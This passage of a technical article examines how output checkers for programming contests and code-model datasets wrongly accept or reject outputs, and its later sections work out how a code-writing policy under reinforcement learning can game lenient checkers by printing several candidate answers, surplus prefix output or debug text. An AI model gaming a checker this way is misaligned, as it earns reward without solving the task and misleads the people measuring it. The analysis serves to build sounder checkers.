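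Two online judges reject trailing output more explicitly. Eolymp's line-by-line checker ignores whitespace at the end of a line and empty lines at the end of the file, but requires everything else to match exactly. On Vijos, one submission failed several tests with the message "User output longer than standard answer."

Even a sound checker can miss the end of an output if the judging system cuts it off first. Li's *Large user output is silently trimmed* reports that PEG Judge, another online judge, appeared to shorten outputs to 16 MB before passing them to the checker. Li complained that this led to misleading wrong-answer verdicts, but it could also hide trailing output. If a program printed 7, then more than 16 MB of blank lines, then 8, the checker would receive only the 7 and some blank lines. DOMjudge avoids this problem by counting any submission that exceeds the output limit as incorrect.

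## Ignoring whitespace, letter case and order

A checker that reads the entire output can still accept a wrong answer if normalisation removes the difference that made it wrong. Normalisation means making the same change to the output and the reference answer before comparing them, such as deleting spaces or converting letters to lower case. The same difference can be harmless in one problem and an error in another, so the choice of normalisation has to follow the problem statement.

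### From strict to loose

The table lists common comparisons, roughly from strictest to loosest. The order is only rough because a checker can ignore letter case however strictly it compares spacing.

| Comparison | A pair it rightly treats as equal | A pair it wrongly treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Every byte | none, since it accepts only identical files | none |
| Lines, without whitespace at their ends | "7" and "7" followed by a space | "#" and "#" followed by two spaces, when each row of a drawing must be three characters wide |
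| Tokens | "3 4" and the same numbers on two lines, when the task is to print one list | "1 2" above "3", and "1" above "2 3", when each line is a separate list |
| Tokens, ignoring case | "YES" and "yes" | "a" and "A", when the task is to find the most frequent character in a text |
| Characters, with all whitespace deleted | "(3,4)" and "(3, 4)", when the task is to print a point | "1 23" and "12 3" |
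| Tokens in any order | "2 5" and "5 2", when the task is to list prime factors in any order | "2 5" and "5 2", when the list must be in descending order |

Deleting all whitespace is especially risky when the output is a list of numbers, because the spaces show where each number ends. If a program should print the sum and product of 3 and 4 as "7 12" but leaves out the space, its output "712" still passes. A reference with ten digits has nine gaps between digits, each of which may or may not contain a space, so the checker treats 2⁹ = 512 different lists as equal.

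### What standard checkers ignore

Testlib's ready-made checkers cover several of these levels. The strictest is fcmp, which compares whole lines, so an extra space at the end of a line is an error. It is slightly looser than byte equality because `quit` ignores blank lines after the last expected line. Lcmp splits each line into tokens and compares the files line by line. It ignores extra spaces but distinguishes "1 2" above "3" from "1" above "2 3". Wcmp also ignores line breaks, so it treats the two as equal.

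Nyesno checks sequences of yes-or-no answers. It converts each token to upper case and rejects any token other than YES or NO. Ignoring case is safe here because the two words remain distinct however they are capitalized.

The problem statement still determines whether "yes" is a permitted output. ACGO's *CF1703A.YES or YES?*, a copy of a Codeforces problem, asks whether a three-letter string equals "YES" in any mixture of capital and small letters, but this applies to the input. The output rules must separately permit printing "yes", and Codeforces authors often state there that a program may print YES and NO in any case. Without such a sentence, the ICPC rules treat the wrong letter case as an error.

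The default validator in Kattis' format is looser than the ICPC rules about letter case, which it ignores unless the problem-setter turns on `case_sensitive`. In the legacy format, a setter can turn on this option and `space_change_sensitive` for the whole problem or for one group of tests, so the same output could pass in one group and fail in another.

A setter who wants line breaks to count but extra spaces to be ignored, as in lcmp, needs a custom validator. The default mode ignores line breaks too, and `space_change_sensitive` rejects extra spaces.

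Setting a tolerance for decimals also loosens the comparison of whole numbers. Under the newer draft of the Kattis format, any string of digits is a floating-point number. If a problem asks for a count and an average, and the setter allows a relative error of one in a million for the average, the validator applies the same tolerance to the count. It then accepts 10,000,001 in place of 10,000,000.

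"Token comparison" can mean different things on different systems. The token checker described in Eolymp's *Checkers* ignores line breaks and lets the setter decide whether case matters. The one described in Piskoviste's *Batch checker*, the documentation of a tool for preparing contest problems, treats line breaks as significant except at the end of the file, unless the setter enables `tokens_ignore_newlines`.

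Piskoviste also offers a checker that runs the standard program diff with the options `-b` and `-B`, but advises against it because it can be very slow. The `-b` option ignores changes in the amount of whitespace, and `-B` ignores blank lines. Replacing `-b` with `-w` would make diff ignore all whitespace, so "1 23" would match "12 3".

### When the ignored difference is the task

Normalisation is most dangerous when it removes the difference that the task asks for. Suppose a problem asks programs to convert a list of names to capital letters. If the checker ignores case, a program that copies its input to its output passes every test. This happens with Kattis' default validator whenever the setter forgets to set `case_sensitive`.

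A program that copies its input to its output also passes a sorting problem if the checker ignores order and the input contains only the list. If the checker compares tokens, the program passes a problem that asks for double spaces to be replaced with single ones. Adding tests won't help, because the program passes all of them. An author can find this fault by submitting the copying program before anyone else uses the problem.

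### Ignoring order

The prompt that *CodeHacker* uses to find faulty checkers gives two examples, both about order. One checker ignores whether an array is sorted, and the other rejects a valid answer in reverse order.

A problem may have several valid orders without every order being valid. In the earlier task of listing jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, an author might have the checker ignore order to avoid writing a special judge. The checker would then accept any list that contains every job once, even if a job came before one it depends on.

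Even when a problem does allow every order, comparing the tokens as sets causes errors:

```python
return set(out.split()) == set(ref.split())
```

A Python set holds each distinct item once, so this comparison ignores repetitions. The prime factors of 12 are 2, 2 and 3, but the checker also accepts "2 3", the prime factors of 6. Some trailing output also goes undetected. If the reference is "2 5", a program that prints "2 5 2 5" passes.

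Sorting both lists keeps the repetitions:

```python
return sorted(out.split()) == sorted(ref.split())
```

If each line holds several values that belong together, the checker should keep them together. Suppose the answer consists of two roads, one from town 1 to town 2 and one from town 3 to town 4. The reference has "1 2" on one line and "3 4" on the next. Sorting all four tokens would make this equal to "1 3" above "2 4", which describes different roads. The checker should sort the lines instead. If the roads run in both directions, it can also sort the two towns within each line:

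```python
def roads(text):
    return sorted(sorted(line.split())
                  for line in text.splitlines() if line.strip())

return roads(out) == roads(ref)
```

Two systems have built-in options for ignoring order. Piskoviste's "shuffle" checker accepts tokens in a different order, which the `shuffle_mode` setting configures. Eolymp's checker for database queries can sort the rows of both results before comparing them. Row order is a separate setting because only some queries ask for sorted results.

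### The phone number checker

*CodeHacker* includes a checker that deletes spaces before it checks the structure of the answer. The checker comes from the dataset CodeContests+ and is for "Phone Numbers", problem 25B on Codeforces, which asks for a string of digits to be divided into groups of two or three, with hyphens between the groups. For 549871, both "54-98-71" and "549-871" are correct. The output may contain only digits and hyphens.

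The main steps of the checker, with shorter variable names, are:

```cpp
string s = ouf.readLine();
s.erase(remove(s.begin(), s.end(), ' '), s.end());
stringstream parts(s);
string part;
while (getline(parts, part, '-'))
    groups.push_back(part);
```

The checker then confirms that each group consists of two or three digits and that the groups, when joined, give the original number.

For the output "5 4-98-71", the second line deletes the space, which leaves "54-98-71". The loop produces the groups 54, 98 and 71. All three have a permitted length, and joined together they form 549871, so the checker accepts the output despite the forbidden space.

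*CodeHacker* warns that the checker may crash or misbehave if an output has hyphens at the beginning or end, or two in a row. Working through the code by hand shows that only one of these cases passes:

- For "-54-98-71", `getline` immediately finds a hyphen and returns an empty group. The checker rejects the output because the group's length is 0.
- For "54--98-71", `getline` returns an empty group between 54 and 98, and the checker rejects this too.
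- For "54-98-71-", `getline` returns 71 and moves past the last hyphen. The next call finds no characters left and fails, so the loop ends without adding an empty group. The checker accepts the output.

If the output ends with two hyphens, the second one creates an empty group, and the checker rejects the output. *CodeHacker* also mentions letters and other non-digit characters as a weakness of some implementations. This version rejects letters. It also rejects tabs, because it deletes only ordinary spaces.

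These faults let a program pass with the wrong format, but not with a wrong division of the number. The hyphens mark the groups, so deleting spaces doesn't change where a group ends. The faults are therefore less serious than accepting "12 3" for "1 23".

### The repaired version

The repaired checker in *CodeHacker* examines every character on the line before splitting it. It rejects an empty line or one containing anything other than digits and hyphens, including whitespace. It then splits the line into groups of digits at each hyphen, keeping the final group even if it is empty. A hyphen at the end therefore produces a group of length 0, which the checker rejects.

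However, the repair introduces a new fault. Many programs print a space at the end of a line, and the repaired checker rejects "54-98-71" followed by a space. A literal reading of the output rules supports rejecting it, but the ICPC rules allow the space. The checker applies the same test to the reference answer first, so a stray space in that file would make it report a failure for every submission.

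Replacing `readLine` with `readToken` in the repaired version would solve both problems. The table compares the three checkers on outputs for 549871.

| Output | Original checker | Repaired checker | Repaired checker with `readToken` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "54-98-71" | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| "5 4-98-71" | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| "54-98-71-" | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| "54--98-71" | rejects | rejects | rejects |
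| "54-98-71" and a space | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| "54-98-71", then "12" on a new line | rejects | rejects | rejects |

For "5 4-98-71", `readToken` returns only the "5", which is too short to be a group. If the first token is a correct answer, `quit` skips the whitespace after it and rejects any further text. The same check in `quit` makes all three checkers reject the "12" in the last row, since `readLine` leaves the second line unread.

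### The cost of strict formatting

A checker that is strict about formatting can reject a program whose algorithm is correct. Kaleeswaran, Santhiar and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation*, found such programs among 2,226 submissions to four problems on the contest site CodeChef. The problems called for dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller cases. Their tool grouped programs that used the same strategy, then used an automated theorem prover to test whether each program's logic was equivalent to that of a manually checked program in its group.

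The tool verified 1,122 submissions as correct, but CodeChef had marked 12 of them wrong. Kaleeswaran and colleagues found that the logic of these 12 was right, and that the faults were in the output formatting or in functions the students had written for input and output.

Twelve out of 1,122 is about 1%, but this is an uncertain measure of how often correct algorithms fail because of strict formatting. The paper doesn't separate formatting faults from faults in input and output functions, and a function that misreads the input is a real bug that a checker shouldn't excuse. On the other hand, the sample contained only each user's latest submission, so the count leaves out formatting failures that students later corrected.

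The main harm to students is the time they spend looking for a mistake in a correct algorithm. Kaleeswaran and colleagues point out that tests which only examine a program's output cannot distinguish formatting errors from logical ones. A checker can reduce this problem without accepting more outputs by giving a reason for its verdict. For instance, the repaired phone number checker reports that the output contains whitespace, so the student knows where to look.

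The argument for strictness is that the format is part of the task, and a program that ignores it may be useless to whoever reads its output. This argument is strongest when the problem statement describes the format exactly. If the statement doesn't mention spaces at the ends of lines, rejecting them tests whether contestants can guess the setter's preferences. Strictness has another advantage in training, because false rejections did much less harm than false acceptances in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. But this doesn't justify rejecting formats that the statement permits, since a correct program would then lose its reward.

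### Splitting before normalising

A checker should normalise only what the problem statement leaves free, and only after splitting the output into tokens. The statement includes any general rules of the contest. For a yes-or-no problem that allows any letter case, the comparison could be:

```python
printed = [token.upper() for token in out.split()]
expected = [token.upper() for token in ref.split()]
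return printed == expected
```

Splitting the text into tokens before changing their case keeps the values separate. Deleting spaces from the whole text can join one value to the next.

If line breaks carry meaning, the checker should split the output into lines first and then split each line into tokens. If spaces are part of the answer, as in a drawing, the checker has to compare whole lines, as fcmp does, because splitting them into tokens discards the spaces. The problem statement should then specify that every space counts.

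## Leniency in code datasets and model-written checkers

A problem-setter can tailor a checker to one problem, but people who assemble datasets for code models have thousands of problems to cover, and most have used a single comparison for all of them. Wang and colleagues list seven well-known collections that lack problem-specific checkers: MBPP, HumanEval, USACO, LiveCodeBench, APPS, CodeContests and TACO. They range in size from 164 problems (HumanEval) to 26,433 (TACO). If a shared comparison ignores letter case, it accepts wrong capitalization even on problems that are meant to test it.

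Since 2025, several teams have instead asked language models to write a checker for each problem, so the rules can vary with the problem statement. But this has produced thousands of new checkers, some of them faulty, and the teams look for faults in different ways.

### A shared comparison function

*testing_utils_codeforces.py* is a typical shared comparison. It tests Python solutions to Codeforces problems and belongs to CCFlows, a project on the code- and model-sharing site Hugging Face. The file is an adaptation, "based heavily on the huggingface APPS metric" according to its opening comment, so the APPS code may behave differently on any of the points below.

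In the version at commit a44c20f, the function `string_compare` takes four steps:

1. It converts the output and the reference answer to lower case.
2. It replaces every run of whitespace, including line breaks, with one space and splits both texts into tokens.
3. It rejects the output if the two lists of tokens differ in length.
4. It compares the tokens in pairs. A pair matches if the texts are equal, if both convert to the same integer, or if both convert to decimals less than 0.01 apart.

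The table shows what follows for some outputs.

| Reference | Output | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | "7 8" | rejects | yes |
| "7" | "7", then 8 on a new line | rejects | yes |
| "7" | "7abc" | rejects | yes |
| "2 5" | "2 5 2 5" | rejects | yes |
| "2 5" | "5 2" | rejects | only if the statement fixes the order |
| "A" | "a" | accepts | only if the statement allows any case |
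| "1 2" above "3" | "1" above "2 3" | accepts | only if line breaks carry no meaning |
| "0.004" | "0" | accepts | only if the statement allows an error that large |
| "0011" | "11" | accepts | only if the answer is a number |

The function counts tokens, so it catches trailing output. It never compares sets, so order and repetition always matter. It is lenient about letter case, line breaks and numbers.

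### Text that looks like a number

The tolerance of 0.01 is absolute, so its effect depends on the size of the answer. If a problem asks for a probability and the answer is 0.004, a program that always prints 0 passes the test, although contest problems often ask for an error below one in a million. The same tolerance is too strict for large answers. If the reference is 2500000.3 and a program prints 2500000.5, the relative error is less than one in ten million, but the function rejects the output because the values are 0.2 apart.

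The function can accept a wrong integer, even though different integers are at least 1 apart. When the integers differ, it then converts both tokens to floats, which Python stores with only about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁸, neighbouring floats are 128 apart, so if the reference is exactly 10¹⁸, any integer within 64 of it passes. Answers of this size are common in contest problems that use 64-bit integers.

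The function can accept wrong answers when a string of digits does not represent a number. Suppose a problem asks for a binary string of length 20, and the reference is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. The function also accepts the same string with its last digit changed to 1, because both convert to the same decimal. On shorter strings it ignores leading zeros, so "11" matches "0011". Testlib's wcmp would reject these outputs because it compares tokens only as text.

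### Tests with missing ends

Codeforces displays only the beginning of a long test and marks the cut with three dots, so tests collected from the site include some truncated inputs and reference answers. The CCFlows file has an option for these, `allow_truncated_io`, which switches to a much looser comparison.

With the option on, the code treats a test as truncated if its input or reference ends in three dots. It then deletes the last line of the program's output. If nothing remains, the program passes. Otherwise, the code drops the last reference token, skips the length check and compares tokens with `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list.

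This prefix-only parsing is deliberate, because if the reference breaks off after 500 values, the checker cannot determine whether a 501st is surplus. But the rule is much more lenient than the missing text requires. Many problems have a long input and a one-line answer, and on a truncated test of that kind, every one-line output passes, right or wrong, as does an empty output. A correct program may also raise a Python `EOFError` or `ValueError` when its input breaks off, so the code tolerates both, and a program that only raises a `ValueError` passes every truncated test.

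The option is off by default in the main entry point, `evaluate_solution_for_problem`, but on by default in the two functions beneath it, `check_correctness` and `run_test`. A developer who copies either of those two into a training pipeline gets the loose comparison unless they turn it off. Discarding truncated tests would be safer, since a test that every one-line program passes provides no information. But it would also remove some useful tests, because the longest tests often expose slow programs and integer overflows.

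### Comparing returned values

On LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, a solution is a function that returns a value. Hugging Face's *testing utils leetcode* compares that value with the expected one in several ways, joined by `or`. One tests plain equality. Others first pass one or both values through the function `nested_list_convert`. Another converts both values to text and replaces the returned value's braces and parentheses with square brackets.

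Joining comparisons with `or` can reduce false rejections, but each addition also lets through whatever that comparison wrongly accepts. The bracket replacement presumably exists so that a solution may return a Python tuple, written (1, 2), where the reference has the list [1, 2]. It has two side effects:

- If the task is to produce a string of brackets and the right answer is "[]", a function that returns "()" passes.
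- If the task is to sort a list, a function that returns the numbers as a set may pass. A set has no order, but Python usually displays very small whole numbers in a set from lowest to highest, so the text of {1, 2, 3} becomes that of the sorted list.

This comparison ignores whatever the solution prints, so trailing output in the usual sense does not affect it. But the code prints its verdict to the same output stream, so the program reading that stream has to distinguish the verdict from the solution's output.

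### How often datasets give the wrong verdict

The effect of a faulty comparison depends on how many programs trigger it. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems against tests from four datasets and from their own system. Half of the submissions were correct according to the official verdicts.

| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
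|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

In all five rows, false rejections are more common than false acceptances. Among the four older datasets, those that reject fewer correct programs also accept more wrong ones. CodeContests has invalid inputs that make both correct and wrong programs fail, so its rates don't show that it has the strictest checker.

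*CodeHacker* reports very different results on the same data. It removed invalid inputs from each dataset, then judged C++ submissions to 2,000 problems. On problems with a single answer, the CodeContests tests accepted 98.96% of correct submissions but also 23.67% of wrong ones. For CodeContests+, the false rejection rate was about 4%, compared with 31.6% in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Invalid inputs can't explain much of that gap, since 99.66% of the CodeContests+ tests passed *CodeHacker*'s validator. The choice of problems may explain some of it, as may time limits and compilers, since *CodeHacker* reproduced the Codeforces compilers exactly.

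Error rates also depend on which model wrote the programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of 27,965 problems, measured the generated tests in CodeContests on programs from three language models. The tests rejected 89.3% of the wrong programs from a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, 84.6% of those from DeepSeek-V3 and 79.0% of those from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's own tests rejected more wrong programs, but their rate also fell, from 90.7% to 84.3%. A stronger model's wrong programs probably fail on fewer inputs. If so, a true negative rate (TNR) measured on older models will be too high for the policy now in training.

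### Checking a checker against the sample output

CodeContests+ has a checker for each of its 11,690 problems. A language model reads the statement and decides whether the problem has several valid answers, which statements often indicate with a phrase such as "output any one of them". If there are several, the model writes its own checker. If there is only one, it picks one of eight ready-made checkers. Three of these compare decimals, with tolerances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. The others handle sequences of integers, a pair of very large integers, tokens, yes-or-no answers and exact text.

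Wang and colleagues test each model-written checker on the sample input from the problem statement, using the sample output as both the submission's output and the reference. If the checker rejects the sample output, they prompt the model again with the sample and the error message.

This test can only reveal false rejections, because the correct verdict is always to accept. A checker that read every token and accepted any output would pass, and so would some poorly chosen ready-made checkers. Suppose a problem allows an error of 10⁻⁶ and the model picks the checker for 10⁻⁴. The sample output equals itself at any tolerance, so the checker passes, but it will later accept answers that are wrong by 0.00005. The test does catch some wrong choices, such as an integer checker for a problem with decimal answers, because that checker would reject a sample output of 0.5.

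One of the checkers that Wang and colleagues print in full leaves any output after the answer unread. It is for Codeforces problem 152E, where the task is to cover squares in a grid of flower beds with concrete so that certain important squares are connected and as few flowers as possible die. A submission prints the number of dead flowers, then the grid row by row with an X for concrete. The checker reads the number and exactly as many rows as the grid has. It then adds up the flowers under the concrete, compares the total with the reference, and checks that the plan covers and connects the important squares.

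The model's code contains no end-of-output check. If a submission prints an extra row, the checker never reads it, and only testlib's `quit` function prevents acceptance. Wang and colleagues modified testlib to make it easier for language models to use, so this protection holds only if `quit` still checks for extra output in their version.

The order of the checks causes another fault. Suppose a submission prints 0 followed by a plan with no concrete. Its total matches its plan and is lower than the reference, so the checker reports a failure instead of a wrong answer and stops before checking whether the plan connects anything. The submission earns no credit, so this is not a false acceptance, but a training pipeline that treats failures as technical errors and skips the test would not penalize the program. Testing the checker on the sample output doesn't reveal this fault either, because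 the sample's plan is valid.

Wang and colleagues observe that the model's mistakes are concentrated in problems with several answers, and that it rejects correct output more often than it accepts wrong output. This is plausible, since a model that misreads a condition may well enforce it too strictly. However, they give no counts, and their test is a reason for caution because the sample can expose a checker that wrongly rejects output but never one that wrongly accepts it.

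Wang and colleagues later make up for some of this by publishing each problem's TPR and TNR, measured on human submissions, and keeping a high-quality subset in which both are at least 0.9. This filter would remove a problem whose checker accepted everything, because its TNR would be 0, but it would probably keep one whose checker ignored only trailing output, since contestants rarely print any.

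They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the subset and compared it with one trained on the original CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the subset solved 81.2% of medium problems and 34.0% of hard ones, compared with 78.6% and 32.9% for the other model. The two training sets contained the same problems but differed in both test inputs and checkers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkers.

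### A second reading

Fu and colleagues paid more attention to the checkers. In their pipeline, a language model decides whether a problem needs its own checker and, if so, completes a Python function called `is_valid_output`. The script takes the input, the output and the reference as three command-line arguments and prints True or False. A model is then prompted to check whether the script handles boundary cases, follows the problem's requirements strictly and returns False for illegal output. If the model finds a fault, it writes a corrected version.

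They tried this on 700 problems that need a special judge, taken from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1. They generated 100 tests for each problem and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95. The first stage produced 334 valid checkers, and the second raised the number to 426, an increase of 27.5%. The remaining 274 problems (39%) had no valid checker.

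Fu and colleagues report that most corrections made the validity checks stricter or the error tolerance more reasonable, and that this reduced the proportion of false acceptances. The counts of 334 and 426 are numbers of valid checkers, so they don't establish that false acceptances fell. If the 100 tests contain only correct outputs, a script that always prints True would count as valid, and stricter checks could only lower the score. The threshold is also generous, since a checker can fail four of the 100 tests and still qualify.

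These scripts do without testlib, so trailing output depends on how the model happens to write the parsing line. Suppose a problem asks for any two positive integers with a given sum. A model might write either of these:

```python
a, b = map(int, output_str.split())
a, b = map(int, output_str.split()[:2])
```

If a submission prints three numbers, the upper line raises an error because there are too many values for two names, and the script stops without printing True. The lower line takes the first two numbers and ignores the third. It looks more careful because it never crashes on extra output, and a reviewer told to value robustness might prefer it.

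A checker that receives whole files as command-line arguments will also fail to start on the largest tests, unless the pipeline delivers large files some other way. Linux normally limits one argument to 128 KB, and a list of 100,000 nine-digit numbers takes up about 1 MB. If the checker doesn't start, the verdict depends on how the pipeline handles a checker that prints nothing.

Fu and colleagues also avoid some faulty verdicts without a better checker. They run two trusted solutions on every generated input and keep the input only if the outputs agree. This removes many inputs with several valid answers, but two programs can still agree on such an input because they follow the same convention. In the job-ordering problem, both may list unconnected jobs by number, and a plain comparison would then reject a third correct program that lists them in reverse.

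### Forty labelled cases

Testing a checker for false acceptance requires wrong outputs. In *AutoCode*, a language model writes 40 test cases for each problem. Each case has a valid input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the correct output from the reference solution, and the verdict the checker should give. The model then writes three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the one whose verdicts match the expected ones most often.

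Scoring candidate checkers on model-written wrong outputs can distinguish a checker that accepts everything from a sound one, which the sample test cannot do. Whether it detects subtler faults depends on the test cases. The same model generates and labels the wrong outputs and writes the candidates, so the errors its checkers miss are likely to be missing from its test cases too. If no case has a correct answer followed by a surplus value, a prefix-only checker and a sound one get the same score, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The procedure also sets no minimum score, so it keeps the best of three candidates even if all three are poor.

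For interactive problems, which have no stored output to label, the system makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "at most". It then selects the interactor that accepts the original solution and rejects the largest number of altered versions.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the selection step on 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 model-written submissions for each, a quarter of them correct. The full system rejected 1.2% of correct submissions, compared with 1.4% without the step for choosing a checker. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 12 of the roughly 5,940 correct submissions. The 95% confidence interval around the full system's figure is plus or minus 0.3 points, so the gain could be chance. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and suggest that the step mainly helps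 weaker models. The result covers only false rejections, so it is no evidence that the 40 cases reduce false acceptance, even though the cases add wrong outputs.

### Attacks from both sides

*CodeHacker* replaces the fixed set of cases with a search aimed at one particular checker. The loop runs as follows:

1. A language model writes a checker from the problem statement.
2. The model studies the checker and proposes a small input with two outputs. One is wrong but resembles a valid answer. The other is correct but unusual, such as a valid alternative to the reference.
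3. The system runs the checker on both outputs. The attack succeeds if the checker accepts the wrong one or rejects the correct one.
4. After a successful attack, the system adds the case to the prompt and the model writes a new checker.
5. The loop ends after a set number of failed attacks in a row.

The weak point is the supposedly correct output, because a model may get it wrong and so "repair" a sound checker. To guard against this, *CodeHacker* uses inputs small enough to work out by hand, requires the model to write out its reasoning, and has a separate model audit the result before any update. In fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems, people had to write or patch the validator or checker. They also reviewed every validator or checker that the process had changed.

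The stopping rule gives limited assurance. If each attack had a one-in-five chance of exposing a remaining fault, three attacks in a row would still miss it about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. As written, the algorithm only includes earlier attacks in the prompt and doesn't rerun them on the new checker, so an old fault can return and remain unless a later attack finds it. The process doesn't rule out new faults either. For example, the repaired phone number checker rejects a space at the end of a line.

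### What refining the checkers achieved

*CodeHacker* separates the effect of the refined checkers from that of other improvements by adding one change at a time on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems that need a special judge.

| Setup | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as published | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| with refined validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| with refined checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
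| with added hack inputs as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The refined validators lowered the TNR slightly because they removed invalid inputs on which wrong programs had failed by accident.

The refined checkers accepted 15.96% of wrong submissions, down from 17.92%, a relative drop of about a ninth. They rejected 3.38% of correct submissions, down from 4.50%, a relative drop of a quarter. The refinement therefore reduced strictness proportionally more than leniency, which fits the remark by Wang and colleagues that their model's checkers tend to be too strict.

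Hack inputs, which are test inputs designed to break particular wrong programs, had a much larger effect, cutting false acceptances from 15.96% to 3.95%. Most of the wrong programs had been passing because no test triggered their bugs, not because a checker accepted incorrect output. However, the two improvements are hard to separate completely, because a hack input works only if the checker rejects the resulting wrong output. Refining the checkers might have made a larger difference if the hack inputs had been added first.

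*CodeHacker* attributes the small fall in TPR at the end, from 96.62% to 96.38%, to programs with bugs that the official tests had missed, so the fall may not be a loss. Wang and colleagues found one such program, a submission to problem 392D that passes all the official Codeforces tests but prints 2 instead of the correct 3 on one of their generated inputs.

Training results agree with the ablation but rest on few problems. *CodeHacker* trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on CodeContests+ and another on the version with hack inputs, then tested both on 287 LiveCodeBench problems. With one attempt per problem, the model trained with hack inputs solved 66.18% of medium problems and the other solved 58.82%, which works out to 45 and 40 of 68. On hard problems, they solved 17.11% and 15.13%, which works out to 26 and 23 of 152.

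None of these figures measures the effect of trailing output separately. The 1.96-point improvement in TNR combines every kind of leniency that the attacks exposed, from missing conditions to deleted spaces, and trailing output may account for none of it. Checkers in CodeContests+ use testlib, so `quit` should already reject a surplus value that a checker leaves unread. Humans also wrote the submissions, which would therefore seldom trigger a prefix-only fault. A policy trained with reward from the same checker may print surplus output more often.

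## What a code-writing model gains from surplus output

A policy benefits from printing extra answers only if they raise its chance of passing, which depends on how the checker picks the answer out of the output.

### Several candidates for one answer

Suppose a model can't solve a problem and instead writes a program that computes three candidate answers, each by a different rough method. On any one test, the first is right with probability 0.3, the second with 0.2 and the third with 0.1. The candidates differ, so at most one can be right, and the chance that one is right is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

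Under a first-match rule, the checker checks only the first value, so the program passes 30% of tests however many candidates it prints. Under an any-match rule, it passes 60% if it prints all three. A sound checker rejects every output with more than one value, so printing all three would make the program pass no tests, instead of the 30% it could pass by printing only the first.

The table also gives the chance of passing ten tests in a row, assuming each test's result is independent of the others.

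| Candidates printed | One test, first-match | One test, any-match | Ten tests, first-match | Ten tests, any-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best one | 30% | 30% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| the best two | 30% | 50% | 0.0006% | 0.1% |
| all three | 30% | 60% | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

Doubling the pass rate on each test multiplies the chance of passing all ten by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but only about one such program in 165 would pass them all.

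The assumption of independence often fails. Suppose the problem statement doesn't say whether a range includes its endpoints, and each of the three methods uses a different reading. The reading that is right on the first test is then right on all ten. The program passes the whole problem with probability 0.3 under a first-match rule and 0.6 under an any-match rule, and adding tests doesn't lower either figure. All-or-nothing reward therefore doesn't protect against a program that hedges between a few readings of the problem, though it does protect against one that makes a new guess on every test.

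With fractional reward, the program averages 0.3 or 0.6 in either case. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic contest problems with a reward of this kind. A rollout earned −2 if it contained no code that compiled, and otherwise five times the fraction of tests passed. On that scale, the three-candidate program would average 1.5 points under a first-match rule and 3 under an any-match rule.

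On a yes-or-no problem, a program that ignores its input and prints both "YES" and "NO" passes every test under an any-match rule. Under a first-match rule, it does no better than a program that prints only "YES".

### One long output for many tests

Surplus output can also pay under prefix-only parsing. Suppose a problem gives a number n and asks for the first n primes. The program below ignores n and prints the first thousand:

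```python
primes = []
k = 2
while len(primes) < 1000:
    if all(k % p for p in primes):
        primes.append(k)
    k += 1
print(*primes)
```

For n = 5, the reference is "2 3 5 7 11". A checker that loops to the end of the reference compares five tokens, finds that they all match, and accepts. The same happens on every test where n is at most 1,000. If 15 of 20 tests are within that limit, the program receives 0.75 under fractional reward. If all 20 are, it receives the full reward under either scheme.

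The program's output begins with the right answer on every test it passes, so the program isn't guessing. The trick works because each answer is the beginning of the next longer one. It would fail if the problem also required n at the start of the output, since the first token would then differ from test to test.

On the primes problem, the model gains little from surplus output, because a model that can write a prime generator can usually also make it read n and stop there. It gains much more when finding the stopping point is the task. Suppose a problem asks for the longest increasing run at the start of a list, so that the answer for "2 5 9 4 7" is "2 5 9". Every correct answer is then the beginning of the input, so a program that copies the whole list to its output passes every test under the loop-to-reference rule without finding where the run ends.

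### Debug text after a correct answer

A program that prints a correct 7 and then "finished in 0.01 s" also passes a prefix-only checker. This is a false acceptance under the ICPC rules, but the program has solved the problem, and it would pass a sound checker if the timing line were deleted. Removing output does not fix the other programs. The one that prints several candidates would be right 30% of the time if it printed only the first, and the one that prints a list of primes would be right for only one value of n if the list were cut at a fixed length.

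A program receives the same training reward with or without the debug line. But if a stricter checker later evaluates the trained model, correct programs with debug lines will fail, and the model will look weaker than it is.

Under an any-match rule, however, debug text can make a wrong program pass. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list, and a program prints each number as it reads it. The right answer is always somewhere in that output, so the program passes even if its final line is wrong. This can happen by accident, and someone reading the program might see only a forgotten print statement.

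### How training reinforces surplus output

In GRPO, the weight of each rollout is called its advantage. Suppose two of eight rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The two successful rollouts each have an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and the others each have about −0.58.

If one of the two solved the problem and the other printed three candidates, both get an advantage of 1.73. The advantage also applies to the whole text of a rollout, so the statement that prints the extra candidates is reinforced as much as the code that computes the right one.

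More generally, if a share p of the group passes, each passing rollout gets √((1 − p) / p) and each failing one gets −√(p / (1 − p)). For a group of eight, this gives:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each passing rollout | Advantage of each failing rollout |
|---|---|---|
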